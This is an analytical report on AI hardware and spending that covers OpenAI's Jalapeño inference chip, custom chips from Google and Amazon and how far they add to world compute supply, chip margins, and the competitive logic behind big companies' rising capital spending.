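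Adding chips adds bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token. In theory, 128 Jalapeños could read the trillion-parameter model about 3,900 times per second. OpenAI put the ceiling at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user, based on bandwidth alone, and acknowledged that the real system is well below that, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In Epoch AI's model of inference costs, a dense model's maximum writing speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make it about 26% faster.

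Software can produce more tokens from each reading of the model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. With seven guesses, one reading of the large model can produce up to eight tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the technique can double speed at no extra cost, while Shan and colleagues estimated that it cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

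### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI developed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI (2026) says it designed the chip from scratch to run language models, including other developers' models, but the chip can't train them.

Jalapeño is designed to move data less. Each chip has six stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). The processor has 64 slices, each with its own portion of memory close by, and a dedicated network carries the results they need to share. On a GPU, data passes through a more complicated memory system with longer delays, which the GPU can hide only by working on many things at once. Jalapeño should therefore lose less speed than a GPU when it serves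 few users.

The table compares it with two Nvidia chips. GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the successor that Nvidia began shipping in 2026. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 288 | 288 | 232 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 22 | 15.4 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 15 | 35 | 13.4 |
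| Power rating (W) | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 | 700 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 1,875 | 1,590 | 870 |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt (TB/s) | 5.7 | 9.6–12.2 | 22 |
| Peak speed per kilowatt (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 10.7 | 15.2–19.4 | 19.1 |

Rubin's memory figures come from Wccftech, which also gives a higher peak of 50. The table uses the lower peak from Shan and colleagues, who count only ordinary dense arithmetic.

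OpenAI compared the bandwidth of a 128-chip Jalapeño system with that of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system. It reported more than 1,000 TB per second for its own system and 576 for Nvidia's. At the specified 15.4 TB per second per chip, the Jalapeño total would be 1,971, or 3.4 times Nvidia's, but the system also has 78% more chips. Each Jalapeño chip has 1.9 times the bandwidth of an Nvidia chip, and 3.9 times the bandwidth per watt of rated power. The system-level ratio of 3.4 therefore overstates the advantage per chip and slightly understates the advantage per watt.

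OpenAI measured throughput by running three openly available models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports the highest throughput per kilowatt of rated chip power. Multiplying this by each chip's rated power gives throughput per chip. Throughput is in tokens per second, counting both input and output.

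| Model | Nvidia chip | Per kilowatt: Jalapeño | Per kilowatt: Nvidia | Ratio | Per chip: Jalapeño | Per chip: Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 (1,200 W) | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.90 | 59,800 | 54,000 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 (1,400 W) | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.67 | 13,700 | 16,500 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 (1,400 W) | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.53 | 12,700 | 16,600 | 0.77 |

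Per chip, GB300 is about 20% faster than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% faster on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the lead at 20–25%. GB300 is faster, as expected, because it contains two large processor dies and Jalapeño has one. The comparison that matters depends on what the buyer lacks. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power but has enough money and floor space, which makes work per watt the right measure for it.

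The results per kilowatt also fit the roofline. Throughput is highest with large batches, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth. With those batches, Jalapeño's lead over GB300 is closer to its 1.8-fold advantage in peak speed per watt than to its 3.9-fold advantage in bandwidth. The match is only rough because the specified peak is for a revised version of the chip, which is about 25% more efficient than the one OpenAI tested.

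Jalapeño's advantage is greater when each user needs fast answers. On DeepSeek R1, it generated up to 700 tokens per second for one user, against 169 for GB300. OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 104 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt when both run at 169 tokens per second per user. This ratio is correct but a poor guide to ordinary use, because GB300 reaches that speed only at the extreme end of its range, where it serves very few users. Software could close some of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT that raised the speed of an ordinary eight-bit deployment of a different large model on Nvidia's B200 to as much as 500 tokens per second per user.

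Neither side used speculative decoding in OpenAI's headline comparison. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with it on GB300 but without it on Jalapeño, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt fell from about 1.7 times to 1.5 times.

OpenAI supplied these numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in its lab. They also compared throughput per megawatt for the whole installation, because servers and networking bring a Jalapeño system's power needs to about 160 kW for 128 chips, or 1,250 W per chip. Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every comparison. The bigger weakness is the workload. The test used inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000, whereas the median request in AgentX's coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. OpenAI has published no results on the AgentX benchmark.

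Rubin is also the fairer comparison, since it uses HBM4 and a similar TSMC process. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out that OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Rubin. Shan and colleagues compared the two chips using Nvidia's July results. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin was using speculative decoding, but the two cost almost the same per token. Part of Jalapeño's performance per dollar comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's. Rubin has time to improve, because its software was immature in July and OpenAI won't produce most of its first Jalapeños until towards the end of 2027.

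Jalapeño can affect the next model only indirectly, by freeing other chips. Suppose OpenAI has a fixed amount of power, splits it equally between inference and R&D (as it roughly did with its compute in 2025), and moves all its inference from Blackwell chips to Jalapeño. At 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt, the same service would take 33–47% less power, and R&D could have 33–47% more. Frontier training compute grows 5× a year, so it increases that much in two to three months. The actual gain would be smaller, because OpenAI can't replace its chips all at once and would probably use some of the freed power to serve more people. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company remains highly dependent on Nvidia.

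### Memory on the chip and models in the silicon

Some companies take a more drastic approach to the memory limit. Groq and Cerebras keep the model in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the processor itself, so the data has almost no distance to travel. But SRAM takes up far more area per bit than HBM. Groq's first chip holds only 230 MB, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would need more than 2,000 of them. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. The current version holds 44 GB, so the same model would need twelve.

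Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured what these designs gain and lose. Groq's chip performed some individual operations up to 300 times as fast as an H100, but it has only 11% as much peak computing power per unit area of silicon. Running Llama 70B took between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. Groq was among the best choices for generating text from a long document only when the researchers ignored the overhead of communication between chips.

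Cerebras keeps much more of its communication on one piece of silicon. On paper, it needs 54% of the H100's power for the same peak speed. But it was also among the systems that used 10–60% more power than GPUs when idle, so an owner has to keep it busy to get the benefit. Preparing a program took up to 5,000 times as long on the newer kinds of accelerator as on GPUs. The newest Nvidia GPU in the study was the H100, so the ratios would differ for Blackwell.

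The start-up Taalas goes further and hard-wires a particular model into the chip. The parameters then never have to move, and the circuit doesn't have to be able to load different ones. But the owner can't replace the model. A developer that releases a better model every few months would need new chips each time, and the old chips would keep running the old model until the new ones arrived.

Model size also limits hard-wiring. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 4 trillion bits, and a Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. At one transistor per bit, storing the parameters would take as many transistors as there are in about twelve Rubins. Hard-wiring therefore suits small models with steady, heavy use better than frontier models.

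### Measuring what a chip can serve

A count of arithmetic operations misses much of what determines a chip's inference performance. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index expresses each chip's performance as an equivalent number of GB300s.

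In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and calculated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is a large gain in the supply of AI services that raw compute figures miss. However, it doesn't show how much custom chips contributed, because the total includes Nvidia's chips, and it doesn't apply to training, which stresses the hardware differently.

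A single index also has to assume a particular workload. Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London built a benchmark that maps cost against speed instead of ranking chips. They write in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

### Where the gains end

Lowering precision has been one of the most dependable ways to gain speed, but precision can't go much lower. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cut the data a chip has to move by a factor of four. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and a 2-bit number only four. Zhao and Liu think that even mixed approaches may reach 2 bits at best, which would halve the data again. Training generally needs more precision than inference, so it has even less room for further cuts.

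*The Accelerator Wall* (2019), by Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, makes a more general argument. It uses the datasheets of thousands of chips to separate the gains from better transistors and the gains from better design. Across video decoders, graphics processors, neural-network accelerators and Bitcoin-mining chips, much of the apparent progress in specialisation came from newer manufacturing processes. For a given task and number of transistors, there are only so many good ways to arrange the circuit, and designers find the best ones early. As transistors stop improving, the returns to specialisation should flatten too.

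The first TPU had a 30-fold or greater advantage per watt, while Jalapeño's is less than twofold. We would expect this decline if this argument is right, although the comparisons used different rivals and workloads. The main reply is that the task has changed, because agents with long contexts strain memory and networks, which early AI chips did little to optimise.

Results from coding agents support the reply. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's GB300 supported up to 61,400 agents per megawatt and the older H200 supported 2,600, a 24-fold difference. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, faster arithmetic alone can't explain such a large gain, and Artificial Analysis credits part of it to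 linking chips across a whole rack and dividing the work between them. Gains like this also make it harder for custom chips to compete, since a company that spends two years designing one has to beat rivals that improve in the meantime.

Designers disagree about how specialised a chip should be. Reading a prompt needs a lot of arithmetic and writing the answer needs a lot of bandwidth, so Zhao and Liu expect separate chips for each. OpenAI chose one chip for both because, as Shan and colleagues explain, the balance between reading and writing changes through the day and between model generations, and each change would leave one of two specialised groups of chips partly idle. Separate chips make more sense for a service with large and predictable demand.

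Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware, whether or not they are the best. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not flourish until GPUs, built for video games, turned out to suit them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. If companies now build chips around today's language models, a better method that needs different arithmetic could look slow and expensive and never be properly tested.

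None of the three models OpenAI tested on Jalapeño was designed for the chip, but its engineers got all of them running well within two months, using AI to write much of the low-level code. If AI makes unfamiliar hardware easier to program, an unusual chip or model has a better chance than it did in 2020. But all three models are transformers, so the tests provide little evidence about how a fundamentally different method would fare. Zhao and Liu mention two candidates: diffusion models, which can refine many tokens at once, and state-space models, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size.

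Researchers can still try such ideas on GPUs, which OpenAI continues to buy for training. It would be harder to persuade a company with gigawatts of inference chips built for transformers to deploy a new method.

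## How much do company-designed chips add to the world's supply?

Outside China, Google and Amazon are the only companies known to have built their own AI chips in very large numbers. Nvidia's chips still provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Custom chips have made compute cheaper for their owners, but it is less clear that they have increased the world's supply, because they come from the same factories as Nvidia's chips and use the same scarce memory.

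### Who makes how many

Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Google designs the overall architecture, while its partner Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. The world's AI chips totaled just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), so the third quarter's TPUs added the equivalent of about 13% of that total.

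The TPU's share of new compute has probably risen too. In Epoch AI's sales data, TPUs made up 13% of the compute shipped in the third quarter of 2024, and Nvidia's chips made up 61%. If total shipments have since grown at their trend rate of 2.5× a year, they reached about 8.5 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs made up roughly 24% of them. Some of the rise is a recovery from 2023, when a surge in H100 sales pushed TPUs down from 21% of the compute that Google and Nvidia shipped between them early in the year to 16% by the end.

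Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's speed on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so together they equal about 0.9 million H100s. Amazon gave no figure for the newer Trainium3. Before the announcement, Epoch AI had estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of Amazon's data centres. In January, Epoch AI also raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, according to its *Changelog*, after experts corrected its assumptions about which generations were in production. Counts of custom chips are therefore much less certain than counts of Nvidia's, which are based on detailed sales figures.

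Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are much smaller programmes, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership totals. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) described Microsoft's effort as struggling. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* reports that Meta is still moving towards production shipments, but Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, listed Meta's chips among those already ramping up.

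A forecast in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) covers all of these programmes. It predicts that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It also predicts that custom-chip shipments will grow 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for GPUs from companies such as Nvidia. If both kept growing at those rates, custom chips would make up more than half of the market in about 2031.

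### Anthropic's orders and Broadcom's forecasts

Google used to keep most of its TPUs for its own work, but it now also supplies them to other AI developers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. In October 2025 the two companies confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUv7 chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying 400,000 of them from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion and renting the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. Anthropic later ordered another $11 billion of racks, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025).

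CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts in 2027, with perhaps 10 more in 2028. For comparison, all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, forecasts that the company's AI revenue will double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again to $230 billion in 2028.

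These are a seller's forecasts, and Broadcom's share price depends on them. Tan says the company has secured the supply to meet them, but he distinguishes between shipping chips and putting them to use. Customers may have to wait for memory, which Broadcom doesn't supply, or for buildings to be finished, so even an accurate sales forecast could overstate how much compute is running by 2028.

Customers can also change their plans. In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i by about a million chips, or 20%, according to TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*. Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026) reported that Broadcom's shares fell 11%. The total number of TPUs may fall by less than a million, because Kuo expects Google to take more of the TPU 8t, which MediaTek designs.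 Tan had already conceded in June that Broadcom was losing some of Google's business as Google diversified its suppliers, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026).

Outside analysts disagree even more about 2028. 龙 reports in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星* that Wolfe Research forecasts 7 million TPUs, while a survey of suppliers by the bank Mizuho points to 35 million. Counterpoint Research expects only 15 million custom chips that year from all the large cloud companies combined. Mizuho's survey figure is also five times the forecast from the bank's own model, so it deserves little weight.

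### Where the saving comes from

A company that designs its own chip can save money in two ways. The chip may suit its work better, as the last section described, and the company avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of production, so:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, which means Nvidia charges about four times what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's margin on TPUs is about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. It also estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce. The table shows how many such chips a billion dollars would buy at different margins.

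| Gross margin | Price per chip | Chips per $1 billion | Compared with a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $25,600 | 39,100 | 1.0× |
| 65% | $18,300 | 54,700 | 1.4× |
| 60% | $16,000 | 62,500 | 1.6× |
| 50% | $12,800 | 78,100 | 2.0× |

If the margin on chips falls from 75% to 60%, the same budget buys 60% more chips. The gain is only 23% if the budget must also cover servers, networking and the building, at another $25,600 per chip. The true gain is probably between the two figures, because Nvidia also earns a margin on much of the surrounding equipment.

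Google's TPUv7 makes it possible to estimate how much of the saving comes from margin and how much from design. According to Epoch AI, the chip costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. Patel and colleagues report that it has the same memory capacity as Nvidia's GB200, which uses the B200 chip, and about 10% less peak speed. Google therefore spends about $13,300 to match the speed of one B200, compared with $25,600 in the table, and gets 1.9 times as much computing power per dollar.

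Production costs explain little of that gap. Making enough TPUs to match one B200 costs about $5,600, so the cheaper design accounts for a factor of only 1.15. Broadcom's lower margin accounts for the remaining factor of 1.67, or about four-fifths of the saving on a logarithmic scale. The margin would matter even more at the $33,000 to $42,000 that Epoch AI uses as the price of a B200 in a GB200 system, although that price includes some server equipment.

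This comparison leaves out any advantage in power use or utilisation. Patel and colleagues tried to include both by estimating the full cost of owning and running the chips. They found that each TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200. Anthropic, which also pays Google's margin, rents a TPU for an estimated $1.60 an hour and pays 52% less for useful training computation than it would on a GB300.

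Patel and colleagues' 52% saving assumes 40% utilisation for Anthropic's TPUs and 30% for the GB300. They calculate that the two would cost the same if the TPUs reached only 19%. At equal utilisation, the saving would be about 37%. The other 15 points would come from software that fits the chip well. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know how to write such software, but a smaller customer might do worse.

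Amazon's Trainium2 looks cheaper still. Each chip costs an estimated $4,000, so Amazon pays about $6,000 for the computing power of one H100, which cost roughly $26,000 to buy in 2025. The estimate probably leaves out much of the cost of Amazon's design team, which does work that Google pays Broadcom to do.

Suppliers' claims about savings deserve more caution. OpenAI's Jalapeño costs almost the same per token as Rubin, as explained in the last section, although Tan said it runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU.

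### More compute, or the same compute in different hands?

If a lab saves a billion dollars by switching to custom chips and spends the money on more of them, either suppliers must make more chips or other buyers must get fewer. In the second case, the lab has more chips but the world's total supply stays the same.

In 2025 the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors was close to fixed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both. A new processor design does little to ease this limit. Epoch AI finds that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, while the processor dies, where custom designs differ most from Nvidia's, made up only 13–14%.

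The growth of new capacity is also weak evidence that custom chips mostly redistribute compute. That growth has not sped up since 2024, and Epoch AI finds weak signs of a slowdown, even though the TPU's share seems to have nearly doubled. If most TPUs had added to what Nvidia would have sold anyway, growth should have sped up. The evidence is weak because growth might have slowed without TPUs.

Kuo's report about Google is a more direct example. He attributes the change in Google's TPU order to tight supply and limited power, at a time when Google was giving frontier research priority for its compute. Although Google has its own chip designs and plenty of money, it still had to choose which chips to go without.

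Custom chips add to the total when they get more computation out of a scarce input, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Google's TPU v6e, which entered production in 2024, had about 93% of an H100's peak speed but used two stacks of HBM instead of five. Each stack therefore supported 2.3 times as much peak computation as in an H100. The small memory made the chip hard to program, and Google gave up much of the advantage with the TPUv7, which has as much memory as a GB200.

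How much the newest company-designed chips add to the world's supply depends on what is scarce. By the specifications in the last section, Rubin performs about twice as many 4-bit operations as Jalapeño for each gigabyte of memory and has 15% more bandwidth per gigabyte, so it makes better use of memory when memory is the limit. Jalapeño has the advantage when electricity is the limit. Power is Google's main bottleneck, according to Patel and colleagues, so an efficient TPU can add usable compute at a site that has no spare electricity.

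AI chip designers can also take manufacturing capacity from other industries. The four largest used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that AI companies could get more of these wafers by outbidding other buyers. This would leave fewer wafers for other electronics, and it would raise the supply of AI compute only if the designers could also get enough memory for the extra processors.

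Over several years, large orders can pay for new factories. Major customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for the memory maker SK Hynix, including the expensive lithography machines. Broadcom is enlarging its factories for the lasers that link chips together. It has also arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by the end of 2028, and the first $35 billion of that financing closed in June. Some of this expansion would have happened without custom chips, to serve Nvidia, but guaranteed orders from several buyers make it safer for a supplier to build.

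Competition may also lower what Nvidia's customers pay. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch. In their view, Nvidia invests in AI labs instead of cutting prices because price cuts would reduce its margin and alarm its shareholders. Nvidia gets shares in return, so the investments are worth less to a lab than an equal discount. Lower prices don't by themselves increase the number of chips that TSMC and the memory makers can produce.

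For the next year or two, custom chips probably affect who gets compute more than they affect the total supply. Google and Anthropic get more for their money, while buyers without access to custom chips have to bid against them for what remains.

### Can Nvidia keep its lead?

Nvidia has competed well for scarce parts. Its share of the world's HBM rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025, even as Google and Amazon increased their own production. US export controls helped by removing Chinese buyers from the market. The large cloud companies, several of which design competing chips, still accounted for about 50–60% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

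Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Many more developers work with CUDA, its programming platform, than with the software for Google's TPU, and CUDA's ready-made libraries help ordinary users get good performance. Google has mostly kept its best tools inside the company. Patel and colleagues argue that Google would need to publish the TPU's compiler and related code to compete for a wider market. Nvidia's investments also give smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave a reason not to offer rival chips.

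These advantages matter less to the biggest customers. A lab that spends billions of dollars on compute can afford to write its own software, and a handful of such labs generate much of the demand. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of chip, including TPUs. Training a frontier model is among the hardest jobs in AI computing, so these examples are strong evidence that custom chips can do more than the predictable, high-volume work they are commonly thought to be limited to.

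Nvidia brings out new chips every year, but Google has been catching up. The TPU v6e came close to the H100's speed two years after the H100 appeared, and the TPUv7 nearly matched Blackwell about one year after Blackwell did. Tan claims that the TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in mid-2026, is at least as fast as Rubin. If he is right, Google's delay has almost disappeared, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

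Few other companies have managed to follow Google. Microsoft's difficulties and Meta's slow progress suggest that a large budget isn't enough and experience with several generations of chips matters. Most newcomers also depend on the same few partners. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Marvell, which works with Amazon and Microsoft, together control about 95% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips.

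Nvidia may be more likely to lose margin than market share. To match what Google pays for computing power, it would have to sell a B200 for about $13,300, roughly half the price in the worked example. At that price, its gross margin would still be 52%.

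## Why do large companies keep raising their spending?

Investors once rewarded technology companies for spending more on AI, but in 2026 they began to object. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell more than 7% in a day. Alphabet kept to the plan despite the fall, even though it had just spent more cash in a quarter than it took in, for the first time since it went public in 2004.

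Companies may keep spending because they fear what happens if a rival builds more, or because they have more customers than they can serve. The reason matters for the pace of AI progress because fear of a rival can keep a company building after the returns have fallen, whereas spending that follows demand should stop when demand does.

### When falling behind costs more than waste

Google's search business took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Chittum. Its growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12%, and some investors worry that AI is replacing it. At an assumed 40% profit margin, search would earn about $100 billion a year, or $1 trillion over ten years if that continued. Google could then spend $50 billion on otherwise useless data centres and still come out ahead, on average, if building them cut the chance of losing the search business by more than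 five percentage points.

Google's rivals can reason the same way, and if they do, much of the spending cancels out. For example, two companies, A and B, might compete for a market worth 100. Each can hold back, which costs 10, or invest heavily, which costs 40. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one invests heavily, it takes 90% of the market. The table shows the profits, with company A's first.

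| | B holds back | B invests heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 40, 40 | 0, 50 |
| A invests heavily | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to invest heavily or hold back. Whatever B does, A earns 10 more by investing heavily, and the same is true for B. So both invest and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't easily agree to hold back, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting capacity.

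The result depends on how much of the market a lone investor wins. If V is the value of the market, s the lone investor's share and c the extra cost of investing heavily, then investing is the better choice whenever

**(s − ½) × V > c**

In the example, the lone investor gains 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than the extra cost of 30. It would break even with 80% of the market. If it won only 75%, the gain would be 25 and both companies would hold back.

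Construction time matters too. If B could match A's data centres within weeks, A would never get its lead and would end up with 10 instead of 40. But a large site takes about two years to build, so B has to place its orders before it knows what A will do. This delay creates the trap only if many of A's new customers stay after B catches up. Otherwise, heavy investment wouldn't make sense for A. If these were yearly profits and B caught up after two years, A would gain 20 in total and then lose 30 every year.

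The trap also disappears if the spending enlarges the market. If heavy investment by both companies raises the market's value above 160, each earns more than the 40 it would have earned had both held back. The spending is then good business, as the companies say it is.

### What executives say and do

In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that investing too little was far riskier than investing too much. Executives also argued that they would find other uses for any data centres that AI didn't need, according to Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024). In the example, if a company could recover half the extra cost this way, c would fall to 15, and investing heavily would pay whenever the lone investor won more than 65% of the market. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said in October 2025 that Meta would simply pivot if it had spent too much, according to eforum2025's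 *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025).

These remarks fit the payoff table well, but executives make them to investors whose support they need. The sacrifices companies make when a rival gains on them are more informative.

For example, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI on December 1, 2025, over Google's Gemini 3. ChatGPT still had a big lead in users, but Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Altman has said of his approach to competitors, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the code red was to last eight weeks. OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping features and some work on agents, although it was counting on advertising and shopping for revenue.

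OpenAI therefore gave up short-term income to protect its position, as the payoff table would predict. But a code red moves people between projects within days, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than of its orders for data centres. The alert may not even have brought the next model forward. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month, but its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the model had been in development for months and its timing was not directly related to the alert.

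The market looks less winner-takes-most than this behaviour suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the business market in late 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputes the figures, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. By June 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but the lead could be fleeting. If leads are this short, a company gains less from outspending its rivals than its executives seem to believe. But their beliefs still determine the budget, and people in Silicon Valley remember how Microsoft destroyed the browser company Netscape.

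The large companies' spending plans have also moved together. The table shows how three of them changed their plans for 2026 over the year.

| Company | February ($bn) | April ($bn) | October ($bn) | Rise in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 11% |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 10% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 135–145 | 12% |

The three increases could be this similar even if the companies weren't matching one another. The companies publish their results within days of one another, so their announcements would come close together anyway. They also buy the same parts. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* reports that Meta blamed its April increase partly on higher component costs, which would have raised everyone's budget without adding any computing power. Microsoft, meanwhile, lowered its plan in October.

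### How cloud companies fund their own customers

Much of the new capacity is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies that build it have also invested in the two labs. Microsoft was the first to do so, with $1 billion for OpenAI in 2019, and it has now invested more than $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The table compares the largest investments with the cloud contracts the labs have signed with the same companies.

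| Investor and lab | Invested or pledged | Cloud contract | Contract per dollar invested or pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Over $13bn since 2019 | $250bn, agreed October 2025 | About $19 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Up to $50bn, agreed February 2026 | About $138bn | $2.80 |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $18bn by June 2026, up to $15bn more | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | $3.30 |
| Google, Anthropic | Up to $40bn | At least $121bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | $3.00 |

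Most of the terms for Anthropic come from its October and November 2026 filings for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference. It also owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, but can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The figures from Parameter for Google's pledge and from index.vn for Amazon's investment in OpenAI are less certain.

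The investors release some of this money in stages. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Amazon's payments depend partly on how much computing capacity arrives, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon has also agreed to keep its stake at or below 12%.

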